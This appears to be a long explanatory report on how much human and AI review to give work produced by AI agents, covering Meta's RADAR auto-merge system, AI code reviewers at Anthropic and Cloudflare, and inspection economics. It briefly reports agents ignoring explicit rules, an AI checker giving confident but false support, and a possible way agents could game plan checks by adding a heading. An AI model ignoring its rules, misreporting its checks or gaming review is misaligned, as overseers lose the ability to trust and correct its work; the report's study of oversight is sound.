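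The test also shows that human judgement of plans is unreliable. The researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement was 68% among the judgements they were strongly confident about after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A single expert who reads a plan alone is therefore a weak check on close calls. Agreement was higher when the proposals differed more in quality, so the same expert should be more reliable at spotting a plainly bad plan.

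Kanke also had the experiments run. The agents proposed and ranked 415, and a separate program attempted all of them. The agents' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that they were any better than taking the first experiment on the list. AI models judged the experiments' value, which weakens both findings. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of early judgement. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave.

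### Which errors need an early look?

An early review is best for catching premise errors, such as a wrong question, unsuitable data or a missing requirement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues kept their basic approach through repeated rounds of criticism, so it is risky to assume an agent will fix a premise because a later reviewer objects. For now, people should do the early review, preferably two of them who read separately and then talk.

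An agent can abandon a good plan within hours, so a reviewer who has approved the plan also needs a second early look, when the agent settles on one approach. For the flood report, the agent could stop once it has chosen a statistical method and send the hydrologist a short note on what it tried and why it dropped the other methods. She could review the note in a few minutes, before the agent has built anything on that choice. Agents in the study ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, so this agent may also fail to stop, and it is safer to have the software enforce the pause.

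Late review works well for errors that can't occur until there are results or text, such as misreported numbers, invented sources, a lucky run presented as typical, and old methods presented as new. The evidence for the last two is in the logs, so someone has to decide at the start to keep a complete record of every run, and the late reviewer has to be willing to read it.

AI reviewers are most useful between these points. They can check every draft cheaply and list its problems. A person then has to decide whether any problem is serious enough to stop the work, a judgement that both the agents and their AI reviewers got wrong.

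## What happened when companies graded review of AI-written code?

Large software companies have already had to decide which AI-written changes a person must read, and a few have published their rules and some results. Meta's account is the most detailed. Over one year, the average change that a person merged there roughly doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Together, these figures would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

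Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, merges some code changes without any person reading them.

### One change on its way through RADAR

Suppose an AI agent at Meta deletes a function that no other code uses. The agent works from a *runbook*, a standing prompt for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. RADAR first classifies the change by whether its author is a person or a program, then by its source, in this case the runbook.

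Each runbook must qualify on its own record. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service). Engineers must have rejected few of them and *reverted* few (undone them after merging). The runbook must also have enough merged changes for its record to be meaningful. If two runbooks make identical edits but only one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that runbook's edit and lets the other proceed.

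A qualifying runbook still has a daily cap, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code. It also bars runbooks whose names contain certain words, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test system unsupervised. Other fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review.

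If the change passes these rules, a machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to do harm, mainly by causing an incident. Meta sets the limit on this score as a percentile. A limit at the 20th percentile admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores.

| Source of the change | What Meta checks in advance | Usual risk limit | Does an AI read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed edit in many places | The program | None | No |
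| Bulk edits written by AI | The set-up of the edits | 20th percentile | Yes |
| Runbook on Meta's approved list | 60-day record | 50th percentile | Yes |
| Any other runbook | 60-day record | 20th percentile | Yes |
| A person | Job, experience and on-call duty | 5th percentile | Yes |

The limits are looser for AI than for people, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow task, so its past changes are a good guide to its next one, whereas a person may write anything. Departments can set their own limits. One has loosened its limit so far that the score filters out almost none of the AI-written changes, which leaves the decision to the AI reviewer.

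That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe and risky categories. Deleting unused code, reformatting and adding tests count as safe, while logic errors, security holes and major restructuring count as risky. The change passes only if every part is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. It must also pass automatic tests. RADAR then waits a set time before merging, during which a human reviewer can still reject the change. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone does, so it's unclear how much review the delay adds.

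If a change written by a person passes, however, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR can waive that later review too if the change meets stricter criteria.

Unlike a defence contractor, the author of a change at Meta does not choose its class. Meta also grades changes much more by risk than by stage. RADAR does not accept any human-written change its author has marked as work in progress, so the lightest review goes to finished work, not drafts.

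The first row of the table describes a form of early review in which engineers approve the program once and then trust its edits. A mistake in the program would be a premise error that affects every edit.

### Low incident rates among low-risk changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, about 62%. It has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth that of other changes.

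Selection could explain much of this gap, because Meta picked changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. In an example Adams and colleagues give, the risk model aims to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then contain only 40% of those that cause incidents. Their incident rate would be about one fourteenth of the flagged group's, even if nobody reviewed either group. RADAR's limits are much stricter than that, and its other rules remove more risk.

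The rates are also per change reviewed, which includes any changes that were never merged and so could not be reverted. If all the changes that RADAR declined to merge had been abandoned, the revert rate per merged change would be a little over half that of other changes, rather than a third. People probably merged many of them after a normal review, so the true figure should be between a third and a little over half.

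Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so the comparison cannot show what human reviewers would have caught in the same changes. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion carries some weight because errors usually look easier to spot in hindsight. But the footnote includes no explanation of how the experts decided, and it covers only incidents, not faults that somebody quietly fixed or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

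Meta also loosened one risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe, but their evidence is weak. The revert and incident rates they cite cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before the switch, so they could mask a modest rise afterwards. They give an approval rate of 60.31% after the switch but none from before it.

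RADAR reportedly reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would mean closing it instantly. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. Either would be a large reduction, though simple changes tend to close quickly anyway. The time that changes spent waiting for review or under review fell by 35%.

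None of this suggests that RADAR is unsafe. Even if it checks dead-code removal only as well as a hurried reviewer would, it frees a lot of reviewers' time. Meta hopes they will spend this time on riskier changes, but has not yet measured whether those changes now get better reviews.

### An AI reviewer for every change

Anthropic still requires a person to approve every change, but it has added an AI review before that step. Its code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were only skimming many changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that looks for bugs in nearly every change, tries to confirm each one to rule out false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. Large or complex changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing as many changes as RADAR handles on its busiest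 days would cost half a million dollars a day, which is one reason to vary the depth of review.

Before the AI review system was introduced, 16% of changes got substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The second figure presumably includes the AI's own comments, so it measures review activity, not errors prevented. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some doubtful findings without marking them. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives no estimate of how many bugs it misses.

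The agents appear to report fewer findings per line in larger changes. Changes of under 50 lines had 0.5 findings on average, or at least one per 100 lines, while changes of over 1,000 lines had 7.5, or fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines. Either small changes contain more problems per line or the agents miss more in large ones. In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have stopped the service from checking who its users were. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

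The internet services company Cloudflare relies on size more explicitly. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) assigns one general AI reviewer and a coordinating agent to a change of up to 10 lines, four agents to a change of up to 100 lines, and seven or more to anything larger. A change of any size gets the full set if it is in a file whose name suggests security. A line like the one at Anthropic would get a light review unless it was in such a file. Relying on size has the same weakness as calling the ventilator's slightly heavier disc a minor change.

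Cloudflare also gives its AI more authority than Anthropic does. The coordinating agent can approve or block a change, and Cloudflare deliberately designed it to favour approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't stop it. A person can overrule a block by typing "break glass", for instance to ship an urgent repair, and Cloudflare records each override. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the AI flagged nearly 230,000 departures from the company's engineering standards in about four months. It withheld approval over only about 16,000 of these, or 7%. New standards begin as advice and can block a change only after a separate decision to enforce them, which gives teams time to adapt.

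### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon reportedly added human review of AI-assisted changes, but the company denies it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, covers both this report and Amazon's reply that no such requirement exists.

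Amazon says in a statement that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the later one did not.

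The claim that Amazon tightened review for its most important systems is easier to believe. According to CNBC, Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers on those systems must get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. This rule is compatible with Amazon's denial because it applies according to the importance of the system, regardless of who or what wrote the code. It is unclear from these accounts whether outages became rarer afterwards.

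If Amazon's version is right, a special check on AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because a person made the mistake. Knowing who wrote a change therefore doesn't reliably show how much AI influenced it. The underlying error was in an outdated wiki page. A senior engineer might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but so might anyone responsible for keeping the wiki accurate.

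### Merging first and cleaning up on Fridays

The OpenAI team that built a product entirely with agents went furthest in removing human review. It had three engineers at first and later seven. Even with seven, each would have had to read well over a thousand lines every working day to cover all of the roughly one million lines. Instead, as Lopopolo explains, the agent that wrote a change revised it until every reviewing agent approved it. Automatic checks enforced a rigid structure in which each layer of the code could depend only on certain others.

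Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But correction took more work than the policy suggests. Agents copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they still could not keep up.

They then wrote their preferences into the code base as rules. Agents now search regularly for code that breaks these rules and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. A bad pattern that agents copy from file to file behaves much like a premise error.

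The account includes no count of failures or of the errors that reached users, and no comparison with a similar product built under stricter review. Lopopolo says only that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", and admits that nobody yet knows how well the structure of such code will hold up over years. The case does show that a small team with tolerant users can work this way for five months.

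The public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied moved in the opposite direction, towards more human review of agents' changes.

### Who pays for the review?

Outside these companies, the person who generates a change and the person who has to review it may be strangers. In Rahman and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, 78% said the number of changes needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent thought it unfair for AI to save an author ten minutes if the reviewer spends an extra hour as a result.

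Survey respondents said how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming the automatic tests had passed. They answered once for changes written by people and once for those written by AI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
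| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the AI question always came second and its wording drew attention to human explanation. The answers also describe what people say they would do, and Rahman and colleagues did not set out to represent all developers.

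In the survey, trust fell most for restructuring that should not alter behaviour, where the reviewer has to take the author's word or check everything. Meta's AI reviewer counts this kind of change as safe, along with added tests. One survey respondent used to skim AI-written tests but now examines them especially hard, because they often look thorough but miss important cases. Meta and the survey respondents could both be right, since Meta's reviewer has to check that behaviour stays the same, and Meta restricts which runbooks qualify. But a company without those safeguards should hesitate to copy Meta's list of safe categories.

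Few respondents wanted to reject AI-written changes outright. Two thirds said they wait for the automated tests to pass before reading, and 57% require a clear description. Vague, generic AI-written descriptions were the most common reason for putting off a review. About 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code.

When asked for one new team rule, many respondents proposed requiring evidence suited to the change. For example, a database change would need a note on how to undo it. Others would limit how many AI-written changes one contributor can have open at once, or send anything that affects security to the person responsible for that area. These rules would return some of the work to whoever submits the change.

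Formal AI policies are less common than you might expect from the complaints. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Hora and Robbes, who found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required some human involvement.

### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

A project could protect its reviewers better if it knew in advance which changes would take up their time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to predict this from what is known when an agent submits a change, such as how many lines and files it alters. They used 33,707 agent-written changes to 2,807 public projects, and counted a change as high-effort if its total number of reviews and comments was in the top 20%.

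Given one high-effort change and one ordinary one, both newer than its training data, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On projects it had not seen before, it did so 83% of the time. Much of the first result comes from the size of the change, since ranking by size alone scored 93% on newer changes but only 65% on unfamiliar projects. A model that used the descriptions did barely better than guessing. If a project set aside the 20% of changes with the highest predicted effort, it would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

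Predicting review effort would help a team plan its week or ask an agent to split up a large change. Using the same prediction to decide which changes can skip review would be a mistake, because it doesn't predict bugs. Of the agents' changes, 28.3% were merged within a minute of submission, which leaves little time for a person to read them. The model learns that such changes need little effort, whether or not they contain bugs. A project that skipped review wherever the model predicted little effort could repeat its past neglect. Meta's risk score is more relevant to this decision because it predicts incidents, although it too can learn only from harm that somebody noticed.

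### Reviewing the plan before the agent writes code

There is little evidence on whether reviewing an agent's plan leads to better code. The idea of review before coding is much older than AI. Kamalı and colleagues mention in their history of code review that Parnas and Weiss wanted reviewers to take a more active part in examining designs before anyone wrote code. But the five stages that Kamalı and colleagues propose for the age of AI begin when a pull request is created, and by then the code has normally been written.

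Cloudflare has the largest example. Its engineers often write a technical design before they build something, and since May 2026 an AI agent has compared these designs with the company's standards. Reimann reports that the agent has reviewed almost 600 designs in more than 3,200 runs. That is over five runs per design, partly because engineers triggered another review when they revised their documents. The agent rated 6% of its findings critical, 65% major and 29% minor. With so many findings rated major, the ratings give engineers little help in deciding what to fix first.

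Reimann doesn't say how many designs changed as a result, or whether the code built from them had fewer faults. The agent gives general advice on quality, but it mainly checks designs against written standards. A design for a service that customers don't need could meet all of them. Cloudflare plans to have the agent flag high-impact proposals for additional human review, while that kind of mistake is still easy to fix.

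Dao and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Agents that included a plan in the description of a change were less likely to abandon the change after a person criticised it. But tasks that are easy to plan may also be easy to finish, and people may not have reviewed the plans. The researchers detected plans by searching for phrases such as "plan:" and "steps:". They recommend quickly rejecting complex changes that lack a plan, but if projects checked for plans with the same search, agents could pass just by adding a heading.

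At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team stores plans for complex work beside the code, with a log of progress and decisions. A person could easily review these plans, but Lopopolo doesn't say whether anyone has to approve one before the agent starts. Of the practices with outcome data, Meta's advance approval of programs that make bulk edits is the closest to plan review. But the published revert and incident rates combine every source, so the effect of that early approval can't be separated from the effects of the later filters.

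## How much review should each stage get, and how is it measured?

A review is worth doing if the errors it stops would have cost more than the review. Factories had to make this calculation long before software companies did, when deciding how many of the parts they bought to inspect. In *Out of the Crisis*, W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, argued that under certain conditions a factory should inspect every part or none.

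### The all-or-none rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a training company's newsletter, lists the conditions. The factory is deciding about one kind of part and tests every finished product. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, a good part never does, and replacement parts are available.

Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of checking one part, and k2 the extra cost of repairing a product with a defective part inside. Checking a part costs k1 whether it is good or bad. Leaving it unchecked costs nothing if it is good and k2 if it is defective, so the average cost is p × k2 per part. Checking is therefore cheaper when p × k2 is more than k1, which means when p is more than k1/k2.

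Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Fixing a defective circuit in the finished set would have cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company was wasting almost $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In another of his examples, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500, so checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions were wrong. The actual rate was 0.1%, which justified checking them all.

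Reviewers miss things, so the rule should include a catch rate, d, which is the share of errors they find. A check now prevents only d × p × k2 of the expected later loss, so it is worthwhile only when p, the chance of an error, exceeds k1/(d × k2). In an invented example for the flood report, checking one number takes 5 minutes, and a wrong number that reaches the next stage wastes 200 minutes. Checking saves time overall when more than 2.5% of the numbers are wrong if the reviewer catches every error, or more than 5% if she catches half. At release, a wrong number might waste 5,000 minutes, about two working weeks, which lowers the threshold for a perfect reviewer to 0.1%.

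An agent that gets 1% of its numbers wrong would fall between the two thresholds, so the river authority should check none of the numbers in the draft and all of them before release. This is a good argument for graduated review even if the agent makes mistakes at the same rate at every stage.

### Is it ever right to check only some of the work?

Under this rule, a reviewer should check either all the numbers at a given stage or none of them, because each is equally worth checking. The common habit of reading a tenth of everything doesn't fit either stage. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, checking one in the draft takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 2, a net loss of 3 minutes, so she should check none. At release, the same check saves an average of 50 minutes, a net gain of 45, so she should check them all.

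Real work fails to meet the rule's conditions in several ways, some of which justify partial review. Most importantly, somebody has to know p. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. An agent's error rate can change when its developer updates the model or the authority gives it a new kind of task, so a sample is worth reading even when the errors it catches wouldn't justify the checking on their own.

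If a reviewer can tell risky work from safe work in advance, she can apply the rule to each group separately. Meta does roughly this when it sets different risk limits for different sources of code. If she can't check everything worth checking, she should start with the items where each minute of review prevents the most harm.

Deming's rule also concerns how many items to check, not how deeply to check each one. Suppose a one-minute check catches 60% of errors and a 20-minute review catches 80%. The longer review takes another 19 minutes and catches another 20% of the errors. If each error passed on loses 200 minutes, the short check saves time once more than 0.8% of items are wrong, but the extra 19 minutes save time only if almost half are. At release, where a missed error loses 5,000 minutes, the extra 19 minutes save time once more than 1.9% of items are wrong. For work with an error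 in 5% of items, the best policy on these figures is the one-minute check for every draft and the 20-minute review for every release. The all-or-none rule is therefore compatible with light review, if that means a short check of every item and not a thorough check of a few.

### Which gates are worth keeping?

When work passes through several stages, the harm from missing an error at one stage depends on whether a later stage will catch it, so planners work backwards from release. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop showed that the cheapest plan in their model inspects either everything or nothing at each stage, which leaves only eight plans to compare for three stages.

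Eppen and Hurst allowed for inspectors' mistakes in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* and found that a single threshold usually, but not always, still determines the choice at each stage. According to *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, inspectors' average error rates can change the best number and placement of inspection points, but variation around the average mattered little.

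Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied such a model at a Hewlett-Packard plant where inspection made up about half of manufacturing costs. Every circuit board went through three tests. The first measured each component, the second ran the board under simulated working conditions, and the third tested the assembled product. The managers had a vague sense that they were testing too much.

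Chevalier and Wein compared all eight plans for three types of board, and keeping all three tests was never best. For one type, the best plan used only the middle test, with an expected saving of 23% in inspection costs, which include repairs and defects that reach customers. For the other two types, the best plans used different pairs of tests, with savings of 20% and 6.5%. The managers had been leaning towards dropping the middle test, but after the study they dropped the component test for a number of boards instead. About 55% of the components rejected by that test had been good.

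These savings are the model's predictions. The plant's engineers believed that they had saved a lot of money but could not isolate the amount. Chevalier and Wein also could not estimate the tests' error rates well enough to use their full model, even after an experiment with nearly 24,000 measurements, so they relied partly on the engineers' judgement. An organisation reviewing reports or code will usually know much less about its catch rates than Hewlett-Packard did.

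The model also assumes that a defect detectable at one test remains detectable at every later one. That is reasonable for a badly soldered joint, but a premise error can become harder to see. For example, a missing assumption about the climate may be obvious in a one-page plan but easy to miss in a sixty-page report. The model will therefore probably undervalue an early gate for premise errors.

### A worked example with two kinds of error

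All the figures in this example are invented. An agent produces 1,000 short reports, each from its own plan. Together the reports contain 50 premise errors and 100 local errors. A reviewer spends 20 minutes on each finished report and catches 30% of the premise errors and 80% of the local ones. The reviewer therefore misses 55 errors, of which 35 are premise errors and 20 are local.

If a reviewer also spends one minute on each plan and catches 60% of the premise errors, 20 remain. The final review catches 6 of those, so 14 premise errors escape, along with the same 20 local errors.

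| Policy | Premise errors that escape | Local errors that escape | Total | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final review only | 35 | 20 | 55 | 333 hours |
| Plan check, then the same final review | 14 | 20 | 34 | 350 hours |
| Plan check, then a relaxed final review | 16 | 35 | 51 | Up to 350 hours |

The plan check adds 5% to the review time and removes 38% of the escapes. More care over local errors could not do as well, because 35 premise errors would still get through even if the final reviewer caught all 100 local errors.

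If the final reviewers relax because they know someone has already looked at the plans, their catch rates fall to 20% and 65%, and most of the gain disappears (last row). If the plan check had caught fewer than half of the premise errors, adding it would have made the total worse.

However, totals treat all errors as equally bad. Compared with having no plan check, the relaxed policy lets through 19 fewer premise errors and 15 more local ones. It is still an improvement unless a premise error does less than about four fifths as much harm as a local one, which seems unlikely when the premise is something like the height of an embankment. Preventing the relaxation would be better, but the organisation can only do that if it measures the final reviewers' catch rate before and after it introduces the plan check.

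### Do late corrections really cost more?

Much of the support for early review comes from the belief that an error costs far more to correct the later it is found. The FDA calls this well established for medical devices. In software, the belief goes back largely to Barry Boehm, who published figures in 1976 and a well-known curve in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The curve used data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other large companies. It showed the cost of a correction rising about 100-fold before delivery on big projects, and less on small ones.

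*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of this effect to Boehm's book or related work. One much-copied table cites nine studies of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's used data from real projects. Four were fictitious examples, and the source of the series 1, 10, 100, 1,000 gave no evidence. The paper also found other reports from real projects, including ones from Toshiba and IBM that correcting an error after delivery on large projects cost well over 100 times as much as correcting it early, but the data behind those ratios are not available.

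They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each error arose, when they removed it and how many minutes they spent. The table gives the median time per error for an early review and a later test.

| Where the error arose | Early review | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
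| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the threefold rise for planning errors was statistically clear. The time needed to fix the most troublesome errors did not rise dramatically either. For requirements errors, 90% of corrections took at most 42 minutes at the first review and at most 126 minutes in the final system test.

This is good evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but it doesn't show that late corrections take little effort everywhere. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, and Boehm's own curve was flatter for small projects. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which includes personal reviews and group inspections at each stage, and they removed 44% of errors before coding. With so many early reviews, they may seldom have had a seriously damaging error left to find late. Two of the researchers also worked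 for the institute that developed the process.

The data also stop at delivery, so they exclude harm and repair costs after release. The researchers calculated the time per error by dividing the length of a review or test session by the number of errors it found, which can hide one very time-consuming error among several trivial ones. Correction times varied so widely that a real doubling could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

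The result of the all-or-none rule depends heavily on how much longer an error takes to correct later. If an error takes 10 minutes to correct at once and 30 minutes later, passing it on adds 20 minutes of work. A perfect 5-minute check would then save time only if more than a quarter of items were wrong. If the later correction takes 1,000 minutes, the threshold is about 0.5%. The best evidence on small projects is closer to the first case, so the time saved by correcting ordinary errors early may not justify much review of drafts.

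The case for checking plans is stronger because it doesn't depend on late corrections taking more work than early ones. In the worked example, the plan check stopped 21 premise errors that the final review would have missed.

### Why reviews pile up before reviewers are fully busy

Review delays work partly by making it wait for a reviewer. A reviewer might be able to finish ten reviews a day on average, with requests arriving at random and some taking much longer than others. In this kind of queue, the average time in days from request to finished review is 1 divided by the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the number of reviews she can do in a day minus the number that arrive. A request takes half a day on average with 8 arrivals a day, two days with 9.5, and ten days with 9.9.

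She has enough time to do all the work in each case. Delays build up because she can't save an idle hour on Monday for a rush on Tuesday. When she has little spare time, a backlog also takes a long while to clear, so near her limit even a small reduction in work shortens the delay a great deal. If she gets 9.5 requests a day and the organisation finds 1.5 that can safely go unreviewed, each of the rest takes half a day instead of two days. This is a strong practical argument for partial review, which Deming's rule leaves out because it assumes an inspector is always available.

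*Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1999) describes the same problem at a car maker developing a climate control system. Changes to released drawings took weeks or months, although the work itself seldom took more than two weeks. In a simplified model, 20 change orders arrive each week and each needs about five hours of work from several people. The average order still takes 56 working hours, almost a week and a half. To be 90% sure that an order will be ready, the project manager has to allow about two and a half weeks.

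Almost half of the 56 hours comes from one specialist who runs computer simulations and is busy 92.5% of the time. Another 20 hours comes from the project manager, who needs only ten minutes to decide on a change but does so at a weekly meeting. The approved orders then reach the purchasing department all at once and form another queue there.

Loch and Terwiesch looked for remedies that need no extra staff. If the specialist works up to two hours of overtime in busy weeks and goes home early in quiet ones, the average time at that step falls from 25 hours to 14. If design engineers prepare the simulation files, the combined time for their step and the specialist's falls from 28 hours to 12. If one person has the authority to check costs, approve changes and order parts, the time for those steps falls from 28 hours to 10.

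For AI-produced work, the equivalent of preparing the files is to make the agent supply its sources and test results before a person starts reading. Adding a plan check risks the same kind of delay as the weekly meeting. If the hydrologist only looks at plans on Fridays, a one-minute check can hold up an agent for half a week.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

These calculations are of little use without an estimate of how many errors get through. The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to put known errors into a piece of work and count how many she finds. If she finds 15 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 75%. If she also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 40, so about 10 remain.

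This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Errors that people have made before are a good source. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked proof, describes earlier experiments by Briand and colleagues in which reviewers inspected four requirements documents. The researchers had put back the 15 to 29 errors that each document originally contained, so they knew the true totals. Whoever plants errors must also keep a list of them and remove every one before release.

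Catch rates should be measured separately for each kind of error, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), AI judges found most of the false findings that researchers had planted in radiology reports. But when a report was missing more than one finding, the judges undercounted the omissions.

Planted errors can also expose a check that barely works. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into data they had collected from published documents, then asked an AI model to check it. The model flagged only one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that were in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers to support them. Its feedback sounded confident, so the tone gave no sign of these failures. Newer models may do better.

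Planting local errors is easier than planting premise errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers in which researchers altered manuscripts, for example by changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. An attentive reader can find such an error without questioning the study's purpose. To measure how often reviewers catch premise errors, the river authority would have to put a mistake in a plan, such as the wrong lifetime for an embankment, and have the agent write a report consistent with that plan.

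### Auditing work that had only a light review

An audit strictly checks a random sample of work that has passed a light review. It measures real errors, but finding none in a small sample is limited evidence that errors are rare. If 1% of items were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. So after finding none in 300, the auditor can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items sampled. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, that limit doubles.

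That makes it much easier to justify skipping a check on drafts than on releases. With the earlier thresholds and a perfect auditor, about 120 clean items would show that the error rate is below 2.5%, which is 10 hours' work at 5 minutes each. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean items and 250 hours. Few organisations will do that for each kind of work, so they will rarely have the evidence to leave important releases unchecked.

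An AI auditor could read far more items, but its false alarms distort the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for them. First, people check a set of items to find the share of wrong items the AI flags (its catch rate) and the share of correct items it flags (its false alarm rate). Then they subtract the false alarm rate from the share of all items the AI flags, and divide the result by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. If the AI flags 6% of all items, catches 80% of wrong ones and flags 5% of correct ones, the true error rate is 1/75, or about 1.3%.

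The correction is fragile when errors are rare. If the false alarm rate were really 5.5%, the corrected estimate would halve, to about 0.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that the correction can also go wrong if the AI makes more mistakes on risky items than on the test items. For rare errors, it is usually safer to have a person confirm each flag and read a sample of the items the AI passed.

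### Recording where errors arose

An easier measure is the share of errors that reviewers catch in the stage where the errors arose. It requires only two extra entries per error: the stage where it arose and the stage where it was found. Menzies and colleagues had such records for tens of thousands of errors. A low share for planning errors would suggest that the plan check is too weak or that the wrong people are doing it.

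The measure makes early checks look better than they are because it counts only the errors that someone has found. In the worked example, the plan check caught 30 premise errors and the full-strength final review caught 6. The plan check's recorded catch rate would therefore be 30 of 36, or 83%, although its real rate was 60%. The figure becomes more accurate as users report the other 14 errors, which may take years for an embankment. People can also disagree about where an error arose, especially when the answer reflects badly on one of them.

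### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a later catch have marks. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used it since 1992.

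Suppose two reviewers check the same draft. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If so, the 10 on her list imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes using such an estimate to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

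Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate at best. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and that the estimates were substantially too low. This is partly because some errors are easier to see than others. Reviewers tend to find the same easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the extra overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many errors remain.

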